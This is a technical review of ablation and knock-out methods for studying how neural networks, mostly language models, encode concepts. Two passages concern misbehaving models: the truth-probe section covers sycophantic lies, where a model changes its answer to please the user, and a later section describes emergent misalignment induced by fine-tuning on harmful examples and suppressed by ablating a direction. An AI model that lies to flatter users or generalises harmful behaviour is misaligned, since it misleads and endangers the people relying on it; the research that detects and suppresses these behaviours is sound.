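A separate encoding, unlike a backup, serves only its own inputs. If a task needs only the number of a noun, removing the noun encoding does damage that the verb encoding doesn't make up for. Removing both does no more damage than removing the noun encoding alone, so the interaction is 0. With a backup, the interaction would be positive.

Number agreement differs a little because BERT depends on the noun's number in its early layers and the verb's number in its late ones. The two encodings are stages of one process, so the interaction should be negative, as in the AND network. Removing either one already lowers accuracy by around 30 points, and accuracy can't fall much below chance.

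A cross-test can also show no effect because the direction was poorly chosen. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) tested transfer by adding directions to the activations instead of erasing them. It used a task about colours to measure whether a model followed a claim in its prompt over what it had learned in training. In Qwen and Llama, directions learned from the wording of the claim, the credibility of its source, the evidence cited or the number of people who agreed all worked on one another's prompts. In Qwen, a direction learned from first-person confidence ("I am certain" against "I might be wrong") had little effect on any type of prompt, including its own.

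The change in confidence wording had hardly affected Qwen's behaviour, so there was little for the confidence direction to capture. The directions from the other cues still worked on the confidence prompts. The test needs to run both ways, because testing transfer only from confidence to the other cues would have wrongly suggested that confidence had a separate encoding.

### Lesions in multilingual models

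The same design works with more than two contexts and with weights in place of directions. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters on English, Chinese and French. They estimated each weight's importance by multiplying the weight by its gradient. Weights important in all three languages formed a shared core, and those especially important in one language formed a set for that language. They then zeroed the top 1% of each group.

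To measure the damage, they tested how well a model's final-layer activations predicted brain activity in scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. Zeroing the core reduced the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by 60%.

The lesion broke the model, so this result is not clear evidence of a shared encoding of language. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, whereas giving every token in the model's vocabulary the same probability would have produced a perplexity of only about 150,000. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of predictive power may partly reflect this general damage. Their random-lesion control doesn't settle whether it does, and they suggest comparing lesions that do equal damage to the model's language ability.

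The language-specific lesions are more informative because they left the models largely working. In Mistral-8B, predictions of brain activity worsened most when the lesion matched the listener's language. The English and French lesions also worsened predictions for speakers of the other language more than for Chinese speakers, which resembles partial overlap. Cui and colleagues chose the weights for their selective importance, so we would expect some selectivity in the models, but they didn't use the brain scans to choose them. The results concern how well the activations predict brain activity, and don't show that a lesioned model became worse at French than at Chinese.

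### One direction for truth or several

Researchers have studied transfer most intensively for the concept of truth. Linear probes can separate true statements from false ones in many language models, and a probe that works on every subject would help detect when a model says something it represents as false. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) argues that tasks do not share a common truth direction. Its probes for different tasks were almost perpendicular, and a probe restricted to combinations of the other tasks' probes did worse than one trained on the task without that restriction.

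Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reply that a failed transfer may only mean that the probe missed the common direction. They propose that general, partly shared and domain-specific directions coexist. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on statements that were true by definition, fact, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on one another's domains. They mostly failed, with an AUC of around 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them.

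They also show why the angle between two probes is a poor measure of how similar they are. The activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so they weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

(w₁ᵀΣw₂) / √[(w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂)].

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. For example, the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if the two activations vary independently with variances of 100 and 1, the correlation is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98, so the probes rank inputs almost identically. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

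The transfer test can also mislead in this example. Projecting out (1, 1) doesn't change the score of (1, −1), so the probes would seem to read separate encodings even though both rely on the first activation. If the first activation carries the concept and the second is noise, LEACE would remove the concept from both scores.

Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one type of truth at a time and then trained new probes on what was left. Probes for the other types still classified examples from their own domain perfectly, but they transferred to some domains and failed on others, which suggests partial overlap. However, a new probe can amplify a faint signal. If two directions are 10 degrees apart, projecting out one leaves only 3% of the signal along the other, and a probe could still detect it without error if there is little noise. The result therefore shows that the types of truth don't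 all share a single direction, but it doesn't show how much the model would lose from the erasure.

In a separate behavioural experiment, Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of a smaller Llama model along several truth directions and measured the log of the ratio between the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers on 1,024 factual questions. Shifts along the domain-specific directions raised this value by 0.05 on average, and shifts along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, since an increase of 0.05 raises the odds by only about 5%.

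One explanation they offer is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. The direction (1, 1) in the noun and verb example is such a sum. Ying and colleagues define a truth direction by what a probe can read, so they count such a sum as general. By the standard Lasri and colleagues used for number, it would be a spurious encoding unless the model relied on it.

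Whether two encodings appear to be the same can also depend on the layer tested. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probes were almost perfect on these statements from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. They may have been detecting whether the city and country belong together, which makes an ordinary statement true and a negated one false. Probes from the middle layers ranked the negated statements correctly.

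Unlike an AUC near 0.5, an AUC near 0 means that the direction carries the relevant information in the new context, but with its sign reversed. Erasing that direction could therefore damage performance in both contexts. An experimenter who checked only the probe's accuracy would call this a failed transfer.

Probes also transferred poorly to harder tasks. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the probe directions. Poulis and colleagues didn't test the model's behaviour. Their harder statements were also longer, so some of the differences may come from the text and not from how the model represents truth.

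The evidence favours partial overlap over a single truth direction or completely separate ones. But most of it concerns what probes can decode. To find out which directions the model uses, researchers would need to erase the truth direction found in one domain and measure the model's answers in the others.

### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

The angle between two encodings, even measured correctly, doesn't show whether the network uses them separately. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the network's use of the other unchanged, including in later layers.

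Two directions can fail this test even if they are perpendicular where the experimenter removes one of them, because a later component can change the amount along one direction based on the amount along the other. Suppose an activation has amounts p = 1 and q = 1 along two perpendicular directions. If a later component adds half of p to q, q grows to 1.5. If the experimenter removes p beforehand, q stays at 1.

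Removing p can also stop the network from using q, even if q itself doesn't change. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(p + q − 1), and q lies between 0 and 1. The unit outputs q when p is 1, but if p is removed by setting it to 0, the unit outputs 0 whatever the value of q. To check for independence, the experimenter has to remove each direction in turn, follow the other through the later layers, and test whether changes along it still have the same effect on the output.

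*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) proves that when activations are sparse sums of almost perpendicular feature directions, changing one feature causes only limited distortion in the output. This limit applies to the average distortion, so it doesn't guarantee that two particular directions are independent.

Researchers still disagree about how this applies to models' refusals of requests. Wollschläger and colleagues report several independent directions, while *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports distinct directions with a shared core.

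### The conflict test

Several encodings can also apply to the same input. On ordinary prompts they all lead to the right answer, so the experimenter can't tell which of them the network relied on. A conflict test distinguishes them by creating a case where they lead to different answers.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, applied it to a simple kind of recall. A model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" It could find "tea" in three ways:

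- A positional mechanism stores the fact that the question concerns the fourth clause, and retrieves the drink or food from that clause.
- A lexical mechanism stores the name "Tim" and retrieves whatever goes with it.
- A reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer, "tea", and follows the pointer back to that word in the text.

To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote another prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They ran the model on it and saved the residual stream at the last token, just before the model retrieves the answer. They copied this activation into the run on the original prompt. In that run, each mechanism now leads to a different answer.

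| Mechanism | Copied information | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Second clause | Jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | Pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| None of the three | – | Tea, if the copy has no effect |

The copied activation occurs naturally in its own prompt. Only its combination with the other text is unusual, and that combination creates the conflict.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran two such tasks on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and ten tasks on two of the models. Earlier studies of prompts with two or three clauses had supported the positional mechanism. With 20 clauses, this mechanism controlled the answer by itself only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers of Gemma-2-2B. Many other answers came from clauses close to the position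 it indicated, so the model seems to have encoded the position only roughly.

In the middle of the list, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence. Which one dominated depended on the answer's position in its clause. In clauses with three items, the model mostly used the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first and the lexical mechanism when it came last. It used both when the answer came second.

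The models' architecture explains much of this. They process text from left to right, so the activation at "Tim" can't contain information about "tea", which comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore has to use "tea" to find a pointer to "Tim" and then follow the pointer, rather than search directly for a name with "tea" attached.

In this design, the model could answer "pie" either because it followed a pointer to "pie" or because the copied activation already contained the answer. To distinguish the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, which doesn't appear in the original text. The model didn't answer "cod" when they copied the activation from the same layer as before, but it did when they copied it from the next layer, after retrieval. So the earlier activation held a pointer, which had no target in the original text, and the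 model could name a food absent from that text once the copied activation contained the answer.

### How the three mechanisms combine

Besides competing for control, the mechanisms can strengthen or weaken one another. When the lexical and positional signals pointed to nearby clauses, the lexical signal became stronger and the positional one weaker. When the lexical and reflexive signals did so, the reflexive signal suppressed the lexical one.

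Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the results in a formula that gives each clause i a score:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R].

i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses indicated by the three mechanisms. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on the position. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive weights also vary with position. They fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B on one task and compared its predicted probabilities for the 20 possible answers with the model's average probabilities. A similarity of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

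| Terms in the formula | Answer first in clause | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional term only, bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional term only, one exact clause | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

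Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare the full formula's average of 0.95 with 0.44 for the older view, in which the model retrieves the answer from one exact position. Much of that gap comes from assuming an exact position, since replacing the single clause with a bell curve raises the average to about 0.76 without any other mechanism. A close fit still requires the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The table shows the same pattern as the answers did: dropping the lexical term does almost no harm when the answer comes first, and dropping the reflexive term does little when it comes last.

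These figures show what the formula loses without a given term. They don't come from knocking out a mechanism in the network, which might compensate for the loss. The conflict test also measures the mechanisms' relative influence only when they disagree, whereas on ordinary prompts they agree. They could be redundant on those prompts because, unlike the number encodings in nouns and verbs, they act on the same input. Testing this would require removing each mechanism separately and both together on ordinary prompts.

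The balance also shifts in longer texts. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the clauses, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism lost influence, while the positional one gained a little but became less precise. With the most filler, Gemma-2-2B had almost no usable positional information for the first half of the clauses, except the very first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of a long text.

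## Comparing knock-out results between networks

Two networks can give the same answers and still encode a concept differently. Within one network, an experimenter can find a direction in one context and remove it in another. Removing a direction found in one network from a separately trained network is usually meaningless, because the fifth neuron in one has no particular relation to the fifth neuron in the other.

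Researchers compare networks by scoring the similarity of their outputs (functional similarity) or their activations (representational similarity). One common way to compare activations is to compute a representational similarity matrix for each network, which contains the dot products of the hidden activation vectors for every pair of inputs. Rotating all the activations leaves these dot products unchanged, so researchers don't have to match individual neurons between networks. Another way is linear predictivity, which measures how well a linear regression can predict one network's activations from the other's.

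### When activations and behaviour disagree

Suppose four small networks each receive two independent numbers, s and n. Each network computes two hidden activations, multiplies them by its readout weights and adds the results.

| Network | Hidden activations | Readout weights | Output | Output without the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (s, 0) | (1, 0) | s | s |
| B | (s + n, n) | (1, −1) | s | s + n |
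| C | (s + n, n) | (0, 1) | n | 0 |
| D | (0.71s, 0.71s) | (0.71, 0.71) | s | s/2 |

A and B have the same output but different activations. B and C compute different things, but their activations are identical, so they match perfectly on any representational score. Knocking out the second unit affects B and C differently. Knock-outs can also exaggerate a difference. A and D have the same similarity matrix because D's activations are a rotated copy of A's, yet removing the second unit affects the output only in D. Removing the direction that carries s reduces the output to 0 in both, so directions are a fairer basis for comparison than individual units.

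In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar representations. Like B, a network can process information the task doesn't need and cancel it at the readout. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without changing what the network did on its training data. The training data fully determine the similarity matrix only for some solutions, such as those with the smallest weights.

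They also asked what might push networks towards such solutions. A and B compute the same function, so neither performance on new data nor robustness to input noise favours one over the other. Robustness to noise in the weights does favour A, because the same noise disturbs B's output more. The hidden activations multiply any noise in the readout weights, and the readout weights multiply any noise in the input weights. If s and n have mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared length of the hidden activations is 1 in A and 3 in B, and the squared length of the readout weights is 1 in A and 2 in B.

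Linear predictivity scores can mislead. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, they depended mainly on the type of solution and much less on whether two networks computed the same function. The table shows why this happens, since B's activations predict A's perfectly, as (s + n) − n = s, but A's cannot predict B's because they contain no information about n.

The proofs cover only linear networks, but a network with ReLUs can also compute the same function in different ways. An experimenter can duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies without changing any output. If the neuron originally added 2 to a logit, each copy now adds 1, so removing either one lowers the logit by 1 instead of 2. Knock-out results therefore depend on how a network computes its function, not only on the function itself. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes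 a criterion from Jacovi and Goldberg under which a faithful explanation should stay the same for functionally equivalent models. Single-neuron knock-outs fail this criterion, which is a drawback for explaining the function, but studying how a particular network works requires a test that is sensitive to these differences.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. The disagreement is mostly over definitions. The paper treats representations as similar if they preserve the same information about the whole input, which means they also preserve the same information for any task derived from that input. B and C meet that standard, since either set of activations could support an output of s or n, but they have different readouts. The survey *Similarity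 of Neural Network Models* (2023) makes an exception for this case. It concludes that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer unless the final classification layer explains the difference.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is the best-studied task on which networks behave alike but may compute differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, so that totals wrap round at 59 as hours do at 12. Many of these networks place each number t on a circle at the point (cos wt, sin wt), where w = 2πk/59 and the frequency k is the number of times the sequence from 0 to 58 goes round the circle.

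In the clock algorithm, which earlier research had found, the network adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates. For example, cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)). It then gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, at half the angle of the sum (or directly opposite), and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The network then doubles the midpoint's angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLUs are enough to compute an absolute value. The score becomes

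|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

An ordinary clock face, with 12 numbers and k = 1, shows how this works and where it fails:

| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Angle of the midpoint | Distance from the centre | Doubled angle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 | 30°, 90° | 60° | 0.87 | 120° | 4 |
| 8 + 8 | 240°, 240° | 240° | 1 | 480°, or 120° | 4 |
| 1 + 7 | 30°, 210° | None | 0 | None | None |

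On a circle of 12 numbers, opposite numbers have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close.

Zhong and colleagues found the pizza pattern in a network whose attention was fixed to weight all positions equally. With the embeddings reduced to one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. A network with ordinary attention looked more like a clock. When they increased the strength of attention from the first setting to the second, the networks switched from pizza to clock fairly sharply, and wider networks switched at a higher strength. Every network they classified this way had perfect accuracy on held-out sums, so the change would not have been visible from the outputs alone. Many networks fitted neither description, and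 only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles at all.

### What removing a frequency does

These networks use several circles with different frequencies. Zhong and colleagues deleted all but a few of them from the embeddings. The pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, though they report 99.7% elsewhere for its three main circles. The clock network got 100% with three. With one circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b.

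The formulas also show the effect of removing just one frequency. The pizza network's main frequencies were 17, 3 and 44. Suppose an ideal clock network used the same three with equal strength. The right answer would score 3 and the closest wrong answer 1.94, a lead of 1.06. Removing frequency 3 cuts the lead to 0.34, and removing either of the others cuts it to 0.14. With one frequency left, the lead is below 0.006. The right answer still scores highest in every case, but a little noise could now put a wrong answer ahead.

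The scores are sums over frequencies, so for any fixed wrong answer, removing several of these frequencies lowers the margin by exactly the sum of their contributions. The interaction is therefore 0, as in the sum network at the start. Accuracy would still make the frequencies look redundant, because removing any one of them doesn't change it. That redundancy is in the decision, since the margin is larger than a correct decision requires.

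In a pizza network, the damage also depends on the pair of numbers. When a − b = 26, the distance from the centre is 0.03 on the circle with frequency 17, 0.53 for frequency 3 and 0.34 for frequency 44. Removing frequency 17 hardly affects these pairs, but keeping only frequency 17 leaves them with almost no signal. Other pairs depend heavily on frequency 17. An average over all pairs would hide this difference between the two algorithms.

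The pizza network had three further circles, on which pairs that were nearly opposite on a main circle lay close together. These circles alone gave an accuracy of 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they formed early in training to compensate for the main circles' weaknesses, and that weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, later removed most of their influence.

### Are they really different algorithms?

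Later work has narrowed the contrast. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. In the pizza network, for example, neurons with frequency 15 respond strongly to numbers about 59/15, or 3.93, apart. One group of neurons therefore leaves many candidates, and combining groups with different spacings narrows them down to one.

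Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the two architectures learn the same algorithm with equivalent representations. They group all the neurons that share a frequency and study the group as a whole. The input to such a neuron in the first layer after attention is approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′),

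where φ and φ′ are phases the network learns. If the phases are equal, this expands to

cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb).

Every neuron in the group then depends on the same two quantities, the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint (apart from a factor of 2), and the group's activity forms a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the activity needs four coordinates and forms a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case produces the circle that the clock algorithm requires.

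Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analysed trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in both the pizza and the clock, and both formed discs. The torus appeared in a different design, which keeps the two numbers' embeddings separate instead of adding them.

This is strong evidence against a difference in what those neurons receive. It doesn't by itself show that the rest of each network uses the disc in the same way, and the results of deleting circles still need an explanation. Networks B and C in the first table would also pass a test for matching geometry. The accounts also describe the computation at different levels. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every possible input and confirmed that it doubles the angle. This shows what the layer computes but not how.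 Two networks can share an algorithm at one level of description and differ at a finer one.

### A direction carried between fine-tuned models

An experimenter can remove a direction found in one network from another in one common case, when both were fine-tuned from the same original model. Such models usually keep much of the original's coordinate system, so a direction can represent roughly the same thing in each.

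In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested whether a direction found in one model could be knocked out in others. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. The researchers produced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with only nine rank-1 adapters, which are small additions to the weights that each read one direction and write along another. They then extracted a "misalignment direction" from one fine-tuned model's activations and removed it from other fine-tuned versions. This suppressed the bad behaviour even in models trained on different data and with larger adapters.

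In the transfer test, this counts as damage in a crossed cell. It is better evidence of convergence than a high similarity score because it shows that the other models depend on the direction. But the models did not arrive at the direction independently. They shared a starting point that may already have contained it, in which case each round of fine-tuning only had to make more use of it. The result therefore doesn't show that models with different pretraining would converge in the same way, and it doesn't rule out additional encodings that differ between the models. Of the nine adapters, six contributed to misalignment in general, while two were specific to the subject of the fine-tuning data.

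### Width, initialisation and pruning

Networks that perform equally well can also differ in how much can be removed before their performance drops. The early evidence came from pruning. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes the 2019 work by Michel and colleagues on removing BERT's heads and a study from the same year by Voita and colleagues, who trained a switch for each head and penalised the network for keeping heads on. The heads that stayed on longest had specialised functions, such as attending to neighbouring words.

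In *Frivolous Units* (2021), Casper, Boix and colleagues measured how redundancy grows with network size. They trained image networks at five widths, from a quarter of the usual width to four times it, and counted two kinds of surplus unit. Prunable units are those an experimenter can remove at random while at least 80% of the network's answers stay the same. Redundant units are those whose activity is almost a linear combination of other units' activity. The researchers estimated their number by counting how many dimensions explain 95% of a layer's variance.

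In networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each doubling of width multiplied the number of prunable units by 3.2 to 3.9 and the number of redundant units by 1.8 to 2.2. Prunable units therefore increased faster than the network's width, while redundant units roughly kept pace with it. Surplus units also increased in networks trained to memorise random labels, so they aren't a sign that a network has learned something general.

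The two counts can disagree completely. Suppose two units both have activity 1, with outgoing weights of 51 and −49, so the output is 51 − 49 = 2. The units are copies, so one of them is redundant by the second measure, but removing either changes the output by about 50. Casper and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that duplicated activity doesn't imply that a unit can be removed with little effect. A unit can also be prunable without being redundant, for example if it carries unique information that later layers don't use.

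The training setup affects whether a network develops prunable or redundant units. In AlexNet, an image network, increasing the width produced more prunable units when the initial weights had low variance and more redundant units when they had high variance. Accuracy held up in both cases. Dropout, weight decay and data augmentation made only a modest difference. This is one of the clearest demonstrations that networks with the same design and training data can react differently to the same knock-outs, although the units were removed at random and the tolerance of 20% changed answers was loose.

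A 2023 paper by Vedant Nanda, Till Speicher and colleagues, *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found that redundancy is spread widely within a layer. They trained a linear classifier on a different set of images, CIFAR-10, using a random 20% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Its accuracy was within 5% of that of a classifier using the whole layer. However, the new classifier could learn weights suited to those neurons, whereas in a knock-out the original readout must use whatever neurons remain. The result therefore shows that the information is widely available in the layer, but not that the original network would still perform well after losing 80% of it.

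### Older and newer language models

All of these networks are small or old by current standards. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026), a preprint posted in May and substantially corrected in August, provides more recent evidence on language models. Henry tracked seven concepts, such as negation and credibility, through the layers of 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. For each concept, Henry compared texts that express it with texts that don't, and measured how far apart their average activations were relative to the spread within each group. Henry then ablated the direction between the two averages, one layer at a time.

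The models seemed to fall into two groups. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, removing a concept had much the same effect at any layer after the concept had formed, which Henry calls redundant encoding. The choice of layer mattered more in the newer Qwen and Gemma models, which Henry describes as having sparse encoding. Henry had predicted instead that removal would work best in the layers where a concept forms.

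The comparison is tentative because the models in the first group are older than those in the second. Henry acknowledges that the two groups also differ in architecture, including how they represent the positions of words, so the data can't isolate the cause. Position encoding doesn't fully separate the groups either, since Pythia, one of the older models, uses the same rotary method as the newer ones. The August version withdraws the claim that a concept's profile across layers can predict which group a model belongs to.

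"Redundant" may also be the wrong word for the older models. If one layer writes a direction into the residual stream and later layers don't change it, removing it at layer 10 has the same effect as removing it at layer 20, even though there is only one copy. To show redundancy in the sense that one part can stand in for another, an experimenter would have to find that the concept survives the removal or returns after it.

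The measurements are weakest for Gemma. Removing a single direction had a weak effect in Gemma-2, but patching in whole activations recovered the concept almost completely, so Henry treats the single-direction results for that model as uninformative. The method is also partly circular, because removing the difference between two averages must eliminate their separation at that layer. Only the effect on later layers is informative. A small behavioural test avoided this problem by measuring next-word predictions. Removing the directions affected these predictions in 27 of 28 models, but removing them at the layers where separation peaked had no more effect than removing them at matched control layers.

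To find out whether newer models encode concepts less redundantly, researchers would need to compare models that differ in only one respect, as the image networks of Casper and colleagues differed in width. They would also need to remove several candidate encodings at once.

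## Controls, measures and the conclusions each result allows

A knock-out study usually reports how far a score fell after the experimenter removed part of the network. The conclusions this drop supports depend on whether the score could measure the removal's effect at all, and on how far the score would have fallen if the experimenter had removed something else.

### What the score can register

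Suppose a model favours the right name by a margin of 4 on every prompt. Component a contributes 2 to the margin, component b contributes 2.5, and everything else lowers it by 0.5.

| Removed | Margin | Odds of the right name over the wrong one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 55 to 1 | 100% |
| a | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 100% |
| b | 1.5 | 4.5 to 1 | 100% |
| a and b | −0.5 | 0.6 to 1 | 0% |

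Removing *a* halves the margin but leaves accuracy at 100%. Whether the parts appear redundant also depends on the measure. Removing both parts lowers the margin by 4.5, which is the sum of the separate reductions, so the interaction in margins is 0. Removing either part alone leaves accuracy unchanged, but removing both eliminates it, as in the OR network. A study that reports only accuracy can therefore find redundancy between parts whose effects on the margin add up.

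Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, removed five heads that attend to the repeated name in OLMoE, a model with about 1 billion active parameters. Accuracy on the Mary-and-John task rose by only 0.6 points, while the margin between the right and wrong names fell from 3.95 to 0.95. Xu concludes that some heads determine which name wins and others determine by how much. A simpler explanation is that accuracy mostly measured whether the right name beat other words, while the margin compared only the two names. The intact model scored the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but the right name was its top prediction on only 58.6%, because punctuation and function words often beat both names.

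Another useful check is how well the intact model does the task. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found 99.3% with very similar prompts. A gap that large suggests an error in one of the set-ups or an unreported difference between them.

Accuracy cannot measure the damage from a knock-out if it is already zero. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, GPT-2 small got every arithmetic question wrong, so removing attention heads could not lower its accuracy. The log-probability of the right answer averaged −7.44 nats and could still fall, so it could still register damage.

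Heimersheim and Nanda point out a different problem with probabilities, which is that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. In a choice between two answers, moving the margin from 4 to 6 raises the probability from 98.2% to 99.8%, while moving it from −1 to 1 raises it from 27% to 73%. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that probability can also hide components that oppose the right answer. If the answer's probability is already 1%, lowering its logit by 2 reduces that probability by less than 1 percentage point. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures such as the margin for finding important parts, and accept accuracy for confirming a result, since we often care about whether the model gets the answer right.

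A margin covers only two tokens, though. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 90%, "John" 5% and everything else 5%, and a removal changes these to 54%, 3% and 43%. "Mary" is still the top answer and still 18 times as likely as "John", so neither accuracy nor the margin changes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions:

KL = Σ p(t) log[p(t)/q(t)],

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities of token t before and after the removal. Counting everything else as one token, it is 0.38 nats here. KL divergence is 0 only if every probability stays the same, but it is positive for improvements as well as damage and doesn't show which tokens changed. It is most useful alongside a margin. If the margin holds steady and the KL divergence is large, the part does something other than the task.

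### Random parts of equal number

Removing almost anything from a network can do some damage, so the simplest control removes the same number of parts at random. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* chose the five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal most hurt a copying task. On new prompts, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads matched the chosen five, which gives a p-value of (0 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.001. But the heads were removed one at a time, so these results don't show whether the five can replace one another.

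The number of random sets limits what a random-set control can prove. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) uses five random sets and reports how many standard deviations the target lies from their mean. A target that does more damage than all five has a rank-based p-value of 1/6. The standard deviation is also unreliable, because the damage from random sets is very uneven. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) found that a few random sets include neurons that the model depends on heavily, and that the spread in damage keeps growing as more sets are drawn. It therefore reports the difference from the random average in nats. At the end of training, 8 of its 16 target sets each did more damage than any of 320 random sets.

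Random parts should also come from the same layers as the target. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing six attention layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B raised perplexity to 625. Removing six random layers raised it to 41,154 on average, because some draws included critical early layers. The attention layers look almost dispensable next to that control, even though removing them did severe damage. Without a layer-matched control, a target can also look more important than it is. When Xu removed five selected heads from OLMo 1B, accuracy at continuing sequences such as the days of the week fell by 81 points. Removing random heads from the same early layers lowered it by 57.5 points, so the 81-point drop alone would overstate the importance of the selected heads.

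Removing the same number of directions doesn't necessarily remove the same amount of activity, which weakened several random controls in earlier sections. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) addresses this by rescaling each random removal to match the size of the target removal. The target is a vision–language direction in the model Chameleon-7B. Removing it changed the score by 15.2 percentage points, while removing 20 random directions changed it by −1.9 points on average. However, activations usually have only a small component along a random direction, so the rescaled removal subtracts more than was there and can create off-distribution activity. Removing other directions with naturally large activity avoids this problem.

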